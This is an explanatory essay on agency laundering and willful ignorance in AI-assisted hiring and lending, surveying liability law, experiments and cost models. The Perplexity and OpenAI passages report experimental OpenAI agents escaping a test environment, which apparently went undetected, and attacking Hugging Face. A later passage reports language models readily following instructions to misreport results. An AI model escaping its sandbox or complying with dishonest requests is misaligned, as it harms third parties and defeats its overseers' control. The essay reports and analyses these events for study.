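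The term "agency laundering" comes from a comparison with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. Someone launders their agency when they are morally responsible for some matter, bring in another person or process that helps to cause the outcome, and present that person or process as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability. It counts as laundering only if this obscures how far they caused the outcome themselves, and they therefore fail to account properly for what happened. That failure is the main wrong, because other people may fairly ask a responsible person for their reasons, and laundering prevents them from getting an answer.

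The clearest real case Rubel and his co-authors give is Facebook. In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica used the company's automated system to buy advertising aimed at people with anti-Semitic affiliations, and the system suggested further racist categories that would make the purchase more effective. Rubel and his co-authors argue that the advertising system, together with Facebook's response to complaints about it, amounts to laundering.

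The department chair knew from the start what the committee would decide, but the definition doesn't require such knowledge. An employer could launder its agency by telling rejected applicants that an objective system chose the shortlist, whether or not it knew the system was biased. Not testing makes this easier, since an employer with a bad test result on file would have to lie to make that claim. Claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency. If the employer says nobody could have known what a self-training screener would learn, it draws attention away from the fact that it chose the screener and could have checked the shortlists.

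A duty to investigate would remove much of the difference in blame between deliberate ignorance and knowledge. Rubel, Castro and Pham hold that to be responsible, a person must have been able to access the relevant facts but need not have known them. So if comparing interview rates every month would have revealed the bias, the employer is responsible for failing to monitor the system, even though it could not have predicted the system's behavior.

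For this to work, the duty cannot depend on suspicion, as Sarch's does, because the least attentive employers would then escape it. It would have to begin when an employer lets a system determine applicants' chances of getting a job. The argument for such a duty is that using the system exposes applicants to the risk, and the employer knows this without suspecting any particular fault.

Some of the gap would remain, because monthly checks come too late for applicants the screener rejected after the bias began but before the next check, and some faults would escape any reasonable check. The employer could be blamed for using a tool that changes every night only if using it was unreasonable, and a well-monitored screener might still be fairer than the recruiters it replaced. If using it was reasonable, nobody is to blame for those rejections, although the employer may still owe the applicants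 something.

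## Liability that does not depend on knowledge

A rejected applicant usually wants the job or the wages, and most of the law that could provide them does not require proof that anyone knew the screener was biased. The same is true for a patient harmed by faulty software. Ignorance is rarely a complete defense to such claims, but it can reduce what the defendant owes, and some rules that seem to ignore the defendant's state of mind take it into account at a later stage.

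### What a careful firm would have found out

A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and caused her harm as a result. A firm can therefore be negligent for failing to investigate.

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care by comparing costs: a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent. Imagine a hospital that buys software to warn doctors of dangerous infections, and could test it on past patients' records for $20,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the software misses enough infections to result in $2 million of harm to patients, and that the test would reveal this in time to prevent the harm. Skipping the test saves $20,000 but adds $100,000 of expected harm, so a reasonable hospital would run it.

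This argument holds even if nobody at the hospital suspected the software. A 5% chance is far below the high probability that willful blindness requires, so a firm can be liable for negligence without ever being suspicious enough to count as willfully blind.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that harm must be foreseeable only in kind, and that the unpredictability of an AI system is itself part of the foreseeable risk. On this view, the hospital can't defend itself by saying that nobody can predict what a learning system will do. The argument is convincing when published incidents have already shown that kind of harm, but less so when no one has seen it before. Ignorance therefore still protects a hospital that tested sensibly and missed a fault that such tests don't reveal.

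Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects such cases to be rare, because one can generally trace the harm to some failure in how a company designed, tested, selected or supervised its system. He sees a bigger problem in countries such as Canada and the UK, where a company is normally liable only through a wrong committed by some individual. If software makes the decision and no employee did anything wrong, the claim fails. Petrin prefers the approach of some American courts, which ask whether the enterprise as a whole fell below an objective standard.

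Negligence law offers little to rejected applicants because American courts seldom use it to compensate purely financial losses. It works better for injuries, including psychological ones. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for negligence and failure to warn in a case brought by a 19-year-old woman, K.G.M. Batt (2026) explains in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* that K.G.M. attributed her addiction and mental health problems to the platforms' design, including infinite scroll, a feed that never ends. The companies blamed her family relationships and disabilities instead. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

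Carelessness is enough for the compensatory half of that award. California allows punitive damages, the other half, only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company that was truly unaware of a danger therefore has a good defence against punitive damages, but the defence is weaker if the company suspected the danger and refused to investigate, because its suspicion helps to show that the disregard was conscious.

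K.G.M.'s case was the first test trial among thousands of similar lawsuits, and its outcome does not bind other juries. It mattered mainly because the claim reached a jury. Section 230, a federal statute, generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects speech. According to Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, courts used to dismiss most claims over algorithms early, either on one of these grounds or because they did not consider an algorithm a product, but now they let more proceed. Anderson v. TikTok (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had allegedly promoted to her. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover.

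New York's courts, including its highest court in November 2026, have reached the opposite conclusion in lawsuits over the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting, in which a gunman killed ten Black people. The claimants argued that social media companies had designed their recommendation algorithms to be addictive and had fed the gunman racist material. An intermediate appeals court dismissed the claims in July 2025 by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the companies if the recommendations were other people's content, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own speech.

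These defences do not depend on ignorance. Henson cites an older case in which Section 230 protected the internet company AOL even though it had received repeated notice of defamatory posts. A platform with that immunity gains no extra legal protection by avoiding knowledge of what its users post.

### Defective products

Unlike negligence, product liability often does not depend on whether the manufacturer took care. Under a revised EU directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless or knew of the defect. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

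A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. So a manufacturer can't defend a medical model simply by showing that it was safe on the day of sale and learned unsafe behavior later.

A patient would struggle to prove a defect in software she cannot inspect, and two parts of the directive address this. Article 9 lets a claimant who has made her case plausible ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. Article 10 then tells the court to presume a defect in any of three situations:

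- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage she suffered.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

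The outcome is less clear for a manufacturer that never ran any tests. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company with no test results has not failed to disclose them, and the first presumption might not apply. But if the claimant obtains a presumption in another way, the manufacturer will have little evidence to rebut it.

The directive does allow a defence based on ignorance. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a firm that didn't run a standard test can't use this defence even if it was unaware of the defect. American law has a similar limit in places. Petrin points out that foreseeability helps determine whether a product is defective there, even under strict product liability.

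The directive does not help the employer's rejected applicants, because it compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and lost data, and its preamble says that discrimination does not by itself give rise to liability. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so it would usually not cover an employer that only uses a screener. The patient with the undetected infection could sue the company that made the software, but would normally have to rely on other law, such as negligence, to sue the hospital.

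### Saying that a system is safe

A company can also be liable for what it told the public. Days before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading people about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The state's attorney general had argued that Meta called its platforms safe for children while making design choices that put profit ahead of their safety. Batt explains that the attorney general did not have to prove that the design had harmed any particular child, because the wrong was deceiving the public about a broader pattern of harm. All fifty states have laws against deceptive business practices, and dozens of similar cases against technology companies are pending.

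New Mexico's statute still requires that a misleading statement be "knowingly made". But the state's courts have held that a speaker meets this requirement if it would have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence, which brings the standard close to negligence. Civil penalties also require willful conduct, so a company that honestly overlooked a problem has a better defence against penalties than against an order to stop making the claim.

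The screener vendor's risk of liability comes from its sales material. If it advertises the product as free of bias without having compared scores by race, it makes a factual claim with no basis, and reasonable diligence would have shown that the claim was false. A vendor that sold the same model but made no claims about bias would be much harder to hold liable.

### Discrimination by effect

The employer's most serious legal risk is a disparate impact claim, which requires no proof of intent. An applicant must identify a particular employment practice and show that it caused the disparity. In the shortlists described earlier, the selection rate is 1% for Black applicants and 13% for everyone else. By a long-standing rule of thumb, American agencies treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rate for Black applicants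 here is less than one-twelfth of the rate for everyone else.

The employer may object that the applicant cannot say which part of the screener caused the disparity. Under Title VII, if she shows that the elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as a single practice, so the model's opacity alone does not defeat her claim.

Not looking makes the employer's position worse, because once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer must prove business necessity. An employer that has never checked whether high scorers are better at the job, or even stay longer, would have to gather that evidence during the lawsuit.

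Ignorance does more to limit what the employer owes than to protect it from liability. Title VII allows punitive damages and compensatory damages, such as those for distress, only for intentional discrimination. An applicant who proves only a discriminatory effect can still obtain back pay or an order to change the practice. If emails showed that the head of recruitment knew about the bias and kept the screener because of it, the claim could be worth much more.

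The vendor may be liable too. Blycha and colleagues report that in July 2024 the federal judge in Mobley v. Workday allowed a claim that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but let the disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings settled only what the applicants may try to prove, but they make it harder for a vendor to leave testing to its customers on the ground that the customers do the hiring.

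The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give these cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints under Title VII, then decided to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against discriminatory effects in programmes that receive federal money.

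These steps did not amend Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so applicants can still sue, and state rules such as California's apply independently. But the evidence is now less likely to be collected. A federal investigator can demand records of everyone who applied, but a rejected applicant knows only that she was turned down, and she normally has to get a lawsuit past its first stage before she can see anyone else's scores. An employer that doesn't test its screener now has less reason to fear that an agency will test it.

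### Answering for what an agent did

The law has long allowed a company, such as Workday, to be another company's agent. Petrin explains that existing law generally doesn't extend that status to software, reserving it for people and legal entities, although a company can use a program as an instrument to act. This usually works against a company that tries to disown its software. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

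Sometimes it is harder to tell whose instrument the software was. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August.

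The federal statute applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes the court's view that the agent is "a tool, not a person", so the access had to be someone else's. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. On this evidence, the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help.

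According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court was also reluctant to stretch a criminal statute because it worried that a novel reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution, and it limited its ruling to the record before it. The decision does not protect AI companies generally. Amazon can still bring contract and tort claims, and a court might rule differently on an agent that connected to Amazon directly from its developer's servers.

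Such a case had arisen the month before, in July 2026, when agents running on experimental models at OpenAI escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had told them to do this. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a court could therefore attribute the access only to OpenAI, but a hacking charge would still require proof that the access was intentional. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that OpenAI probably did not violate the hacking statute, partly because no human decided to break in.

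Some people have compared the attack with the case of Robert Morris, whom a jury convicted under the same law after a program he released in 1988 disabled parts of the early internet. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not expect the damage. The statute requires intention, so ignorance may be close to a complete defense for OpenAI. Willful blindness would not obviously help a prosecutor, since it substitutes for knowledge rather than intention.

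California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose different claims, suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. A prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would need to say which happened, because ignoring a sign requires noticing it, but California's theory is meant to succeed either way.

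OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. In a hacking case, that lack of knowledge would be part of the defence, but the complaint cites it as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring.

The unfair competition claim covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts do not require intent to deceive, only that a statement was likely to mislead the public. OpenAI had assured people that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. If that was untrue, the company's ignorance of the escape makes the assurance look worse, because constant oversight should have detected the escape.

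The nuisance claim may require proof of knowledge, because in litigation over lead paint California's appeals courts tied nuisance liability to promoting the paint while knowing of the hazard. That may be why the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acted "knowingly". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which concerns OpenAI's conduct and not anyone's state of mind. The alleged knowledge is of a general danger, which is much easier to prove than knowledge that particular agents were attacking a particular company.

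The state wants court orders, the return of profits and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties against the two named defendants would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size. The total could be far higher if a court counted each person misled by OpenAI's safety claims as a violation. The court orders and the return of profits probably matter more than the penalties. The California Attorney General's Office argues in an announcement that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, a common reason for imposing liability without much regard to fault.

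No court has ruled on these claims. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but using it as a defence would weaken OpenAI's position, because a problem that the whole industry has identified is foreseeable.

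### Directors who arrange not to hear

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to learn of problems in the company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the main authority is a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after employees allegedly made illegal payments to doctors for referrals. The judge said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of an ice cream company whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Food safety was essential to the business, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for dealing with it.

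The duty is very hard to enforce, although it sounds like a ban on organised ignorance. A director is liable only for bad faith, which means making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Even gross carelessness is not enough. The claim also belongs to the company, so any money goes to the company, not to the people it harmed.

Blycha and colleagues take a stricter view of directors' duties. They believe that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, and argue that harm from such use is something a director ought to know about. They rely on Australian and British law as well as the Delaware cases. Their argument fits a duty of reasonable care, as in Australia, but failing to know what one ought to know does not amount to bad faith in Delaware. A Delaware board that set up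 a poor system for tracking AI and paid some attention to it would probably not be liable.

Courts have said almost nothing specific about directors and AI. Petrin suggests that boards can learn what their duties involve from cases that outsiders bring against companies. On that approach, the directors of a company that sells screening software can learn from Mobley that discrimination is a central risk, and they would struggle to explain why nobody reported on it to them. The directors of the employer in the example can defend themselves more easily, because hiring software is a small part of what most companies do. A board that has never heard of the screener has probably not acted in bad faith.

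### The routes compared

| Route | State of mind the claimant must prove | What not looking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | None beyond a failure to take reasonable care | It can itself be the failure. Real ignorance helps against punitive damages. |
| EU product liability | None | It leaves fewer documents to disclose, but also less evidence to rebut a presumption of defect. |
| Misleading the public (New Mexico) | Knowledge, which includes what reasonable diligence would have revealed; willfulness for penalties | It is no excuse for an unfounded safety claim, but may help against penalties. |
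| Disparate impact | None | It makes business necessity harder to prove. Without intent, the employer owes back pay but not damages for distress. |
| Federal hacking law | Intentional access | It may defeat the claim if no person chose to access the system. |
| California's claims against OpenAI | No intent to deceive for unfair competition; possibly knowledge of the hazard for nuisance | The state uses it as evidence of poor monitoring. |
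| Directors' oversight (Caremark) | Bad faith | It creates liability only if the board made no real attempt to be informed, or consciously ignored its own reporting system. |

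## Why not looking can pay

Refusing to test a screener can spare a manager from dealing with a bad result and the company from paying for a repair, even though an employer that never tests can still lose a disparate impact case. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of avoidance in individuals, by offering them small sums of money and a chance not to find out how their choices affect someone else.

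### Declining free information

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Each participant chose between two options that also paid an anonymous partner. Option A gave the participant $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave them $5 each. When participants could see these payoffs, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that their partner would get $4 more.

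Another group saw only their own payoffs. The partner's payoffs were equally likely to be the ones above or the reverse, with $5 from option A and $1 from option B. Participants could click a button to find out which, for free. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44% did not click, and that 86% of those took the $6. Of those who clicked and learned that option A would hurt their partner, only 25% chose it.

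The harm in this game comes from not clicking to find out which payoffs apply. A participant who doesn't know gives the partner $3 on average whichever option he picks, so he may as well take the $6. If he clicked and always chose the better option for his partner, he would average $5.50 and the partner would always get $5. Not clicking therefore earns him an average of 50 cents more and costs the partner an average of $2.

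Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people who act fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann describes a more charitable explanation, that some people sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are uncertain. A manager who believed this might start testing once told she had a duty to check, while a manager who wanted an excuse not to test would look for another one.

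Later experiments have mostly confirmed the original result. Vu and colleagues' *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) pooled studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily obtainable information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when the experimenters provided it.

Results vary widely around the average. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, looked at 14 studies that used the original game and found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, depending on the study. Small details of presentation seem to matter. In one experiment, ignorance was much rarer when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and rarer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. A vendor that printed interview rates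 by race on the first page of its monthly report would probably leave fewer managers ignorant than one that supplied the same figures on request. Grossman and Hua also warn that some participants were just inattentive.

### Wanting the prediction but not the explanation

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a similar experiment in a setting closer to hiring. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender that was considering real loans of $10,000. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that the 2,512 participants, recruited online, saw pairs of unemployed borrowers and information such as their income, race and gender. An AI system put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

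Chan paid one group of participants a fixed $0.50 bonus and the other $1.00 if the loan succeeded, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study. Most participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the rating, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the rating but more likely to avoid the explanation. Altiorem puts the difference in avoidance at 8.8 percentage points, and the Institute at about 10 points in a version of the study that drew attention to checking for unfairness.

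These participants might just have found explanations tedious. To rule this out, Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), included a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The difference between the two groups then almost vanished, which suggests that people were avoiding news about discrimination in particular. The exact strength of this result is uncertain. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a November 2025 version, in which the effect "disappeared" when demographics were hidden. In the 2026 abstract, the effect only "faded".

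Participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally when an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, and the two figures together imply a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Not knowing about the bias therefore kept some people from overriding the AI, but roughly three-quarters of those who learned of it still did not treat the borrowers equally.

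A second experiment found that people also neglect explanations for reasons unrelated to guilt. Participants considered a loan that an AI had marked as high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to find out whether the employment gap was the reason. The experimenters then told them that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, participants could now discount the AI's warning. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenters guided them through the logic, and then by 23.7%.

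A personnel manager who knows that the old records counted parental leave as a departure is in much the same position. Her knowledge makes an explanation of the screener's scores more useful, but she may not realise this, and could leave the screener unexamined without wanting to stay ignorant.

Chan's participants made a single decision for at most a dollar, with no colleagues or regulators watching, so the percentages may not hold in real companies. Still, the effect of the bonus is a reason for companies to be careful about how they pay people. Recruiters who earn more when new staff stay for two years have the same kind of incentive as the loan officers who earned more when borrowers repaid.

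### Giving a machine a vague goal

Giving vague instructions can also get a person a result she would be ashamed to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Each of 597 participants had to report ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

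Among participants who reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. When they had to tell it exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75% gave honest instructions. When they trained it by picking a set of examples, only about half did. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% did. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same pattern among the half who chose to.

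Köbis and colleagues think that a vague instruction makes cheating morally easier because the person never has to spell out the lie. Participants probably knew what the machine would do, since a separate group was asked what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, and their most common answers were correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people like being able to deny what they asked for than that they avoid learning what they will get.

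The same could happen in hiring. A manager who would never write "reject women who may take parental leave" might happily ask a vendor for people who will stay. If she suspects that both requests would have the same result, the vague one lets her get that result without giving the explicit instruction.

Delegating to a machine may also remove someone who would have objected. In another study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. This share did not clearly differ between instructions for people and for machines. Many human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by obeying. Three of the four language models tested complied with 98% of these requests, and the fourth with 79%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Explicitly forbidding the models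 to misreport the rolls reduced compliance most.

### How much blame ignorance saves

People can reduce the blame they receive by avoiding knowledge. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, review experiments and find that people blame someone who was willfully ignorant less than someone who knew, but more than someone who was innocently ignorant. The public therefore seems not to share the Ninth Circuit's view in *Jewell* that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable.

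Kirfel and colleagues suggest several reasons why people blame deliberate ignorance more than innocent ignorance. People tend to assume that someone who avoids information already suspects what it will show. They also doubt that knowing would have changed what the person did. In one experiment, participants thought a chief executive who had chosen not to learn about a product's harmful effects was more likely than an innocently ignorant one to have launched it even if he had known. People also infer that someone who avoids information cares little about others, though they blame that person less if finding out would have been expensive.

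Ignorance therefore reduces blame most when it looks accidental. If the head of recruitment cancels a scheduled test, people will draw all of these conclusions about her, but if she never arranges one, they may think it didn't occur to her.

Chan also measured blame by letting participants pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus. Altiorem reports penalties averaging 13.3% of earnings for loan officers who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn about the bias, but Altiorem does not identify the comparison group. The result would fit the pattern Kirfel and colleagues describe if that group had no chance to find out about the bias, but would conflict with it if the group knew.

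### The cost of testing for an employer

An employer can have a reason not to test even if none of its managers would feel guilty about a bad result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the screener has a defect that marks Black applicants down. A test costs $0.2 million and would certainly find the defect. Repairing it would cost $5 million, and leaving it would do $20 million of harm to applicants. If the employer knows about the defect and leaves it, there is an 80% chance that a court will make it pay for all the harm. If the employer doesn't know, the chance is 10%.

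Disparate impact claims don't require proof that the employer knew of the disparity, so the low figure for an ignorant employer mainly reflects the practical difficulty of bringing a claim. Rejected applicants rarely see anyone else's scores, and if the employer never tested for disparities, the applicants' lawyers have no report to find.

| Choice | Expected cost to the employer ($ million) | Expected cost to everyone, including the employer ($ million) |
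|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Test and repair any defect | 0.2 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.7 | 0.2 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.7 |
| Test but leave any defect | 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 5 | 0.2 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.2 |

Not testing saves the employer $1.1 million on average and costs society as a whole $4.3 million. The price of the test has little effect on this result. Even if the test were free, testing would cost the employer $1.5 million, because it would have to pay for the repair whenever it found a defect. With these figures, testing is cheaper for the employer only if a repair costs less than about $1.3 million.

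Harsher treatment of employers that know about a defect would not help either. If courts held them liable every time instead of 80% of the time, leaving a known defect unrepaired would cost more, but the employer already avoids this by either repairing any defect it finds or not testing.

Greater suspicion can make testing less attractive. If the chance of a defect is 60%, not testing costs the employer $1.2 million and testing costs $3.2 million, so the saving from not testing grows from $1.1 million to $2 million. The willful blindness doctrine is meant to prevent this. If a court treated the suspicious employer as if it knew of the defect, with the same 80% chance of liability, not testing would cost it $9.6 million. But the court would need evidence of what the employer's managers suspected and how they avoided confirming it, and a careful employer may not leave any.

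A legislature could instead make ignorance more expensive, regardless of what the employer suspected. With a 30% chance of a defect, the expected cost of not testing is $6 million multiplied by the chance that an ignorant employer is held liable. This exceeds the $1.7 million cost of testing once the chance of liability is above about 28%. Making it easier for applicants to obtain screening records could raise that chance.

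Another option is to fine employers for not testing. The fine would have to cost them more than $1.1 million on average, counting those who aren't caught. If an agency catches only one in ten employers who don't test, the fine must exceed $11 million. If it catches half, the fine must exceed $2.2 million. An agency might well catch half, since asking whether a test report exists is much easier than proving that a screener is biased.

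Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the general problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Under strict liability, a firm has the right incentive to learn about a risk because it pays for all the harm it causes. The employer would compare $6 million with $1.7 million, as society does, and would test. Under a negligence rule, the incentive depends on what courts count as carelessness. Ignorance can protect a firm if courts ask only whether it took sensible precautions given what it knew, but not if they also ask whether it should have found out more.

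This reasoning assumes that firms pay for the harm they are liable for. In practice, many victims never sue, and some firms could not pay if sued. A small screening vendor with $5 million in assets can lose at most that much in court. Even if it were certain to be held liable for any defect, skipping the test would cost it $1.5 million on average, less than the $1.7 million it would spend on testing and repairs.

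### Lawyers' reasons for not testing

An employer's lawyers may advise against testing the screener because rejected applicants who sue could obtain the results. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A test report could show how large the disparity was, when the employer learned of it and what it did next. Attorney-client privilege does not make the underlying facts secret, and it may not protect tests that an employer runs for ordinary business reasons.

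The argument against testing is strong for a company that would ignore a bad result, but weaker for one that would act on it, because the test report would then help show that the company found a problem and fixed it. Some laws also reduce the risk of testing by protecting companies that test themselves.

Another worry is that correcting the problem could itself lead to a lawsuit. In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters promotion exams. White candidates did considerably better than Black candidates, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that an employer can't discard results because of race to avoid disparate impact liability unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

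An employer that finds its screener is biased against Black applicants may fear being sued by them if it keeps the screener and by white applicants if it drops it. It can't solve the problem by adding points to Black applicants' scores, because Title VII forbids adjusting scores on employment tests by race. A lawyer might reasonably conclude that the employer is safer not knowing whether the screener is biased.

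But Ricci is a poor reason never to test a screener. New Haven discarded the results of examinations that candidates had already taken, many after months of study. The Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it uses a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Replacing the screener before the next round of hiring looks much more like this than like what New Haven did. Cancelling interviews already promised to applicants would be closer to New Haven's decision.

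The ruling even gives employers a reason to test their screeners early. If an employer needs a strong basis in evidence to change its selection method, testing the screener is an obvious way to get it. An employer that tests before launch can also change the screener before any applicant has a result that the change could take away.

### Pressures to look

Ignorance can damage a company's reputation once the harm becomes public. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg admitted to Congress that Facebook should have known the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. As Kirfel and colleagues recount, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that this was "in effect willful blindness".

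This fear encourages testing more when exposure is more likely. If an unrepaired defect in the screener has a one in ten chance of becoming public, the scandal would have to cost the employer about $37 million before testing became the cheaper choice. A famous company might well lose that much in sales and job applications, but an obscure one would not. The vendor has more to fear than most of its customers, because a scandal at one employer could lose it business with all the others.

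Insurance can weaken or strengthen an employer's incentive to test. If an existing policy would pay for the harm, the employer has even less reason to test. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. In one survey, nearly half the Lloyd's of London underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, which would leave companies to pay for the harm themselves.

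Trout and colleagues want insurers to require tests of AI systems and use the results to set prices. In the employer's case, a premium that was $1.1 million higher for an untested screener would cancel out the saving from not testing. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from such a market, but the proposal has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. However, an insurer that asked only about known defects would reward an employer for not looking, because an employer that has never tested can truthfully say it knows of none.

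The most dependable reason to test is that some defects cost the employer money. If the screener prefers people who live near an office that nobody visits, the employer ends up with worse staff and has a strong reason to find out. In the cost model, testing pays only if a defect would cost the employer at least about $3.7 million in bad hires, on top of any liability. Even then, the manager who decides whether to test may not feel the loss, because it takes two years to learn whether new staff stay that long, and by then she may have another job.

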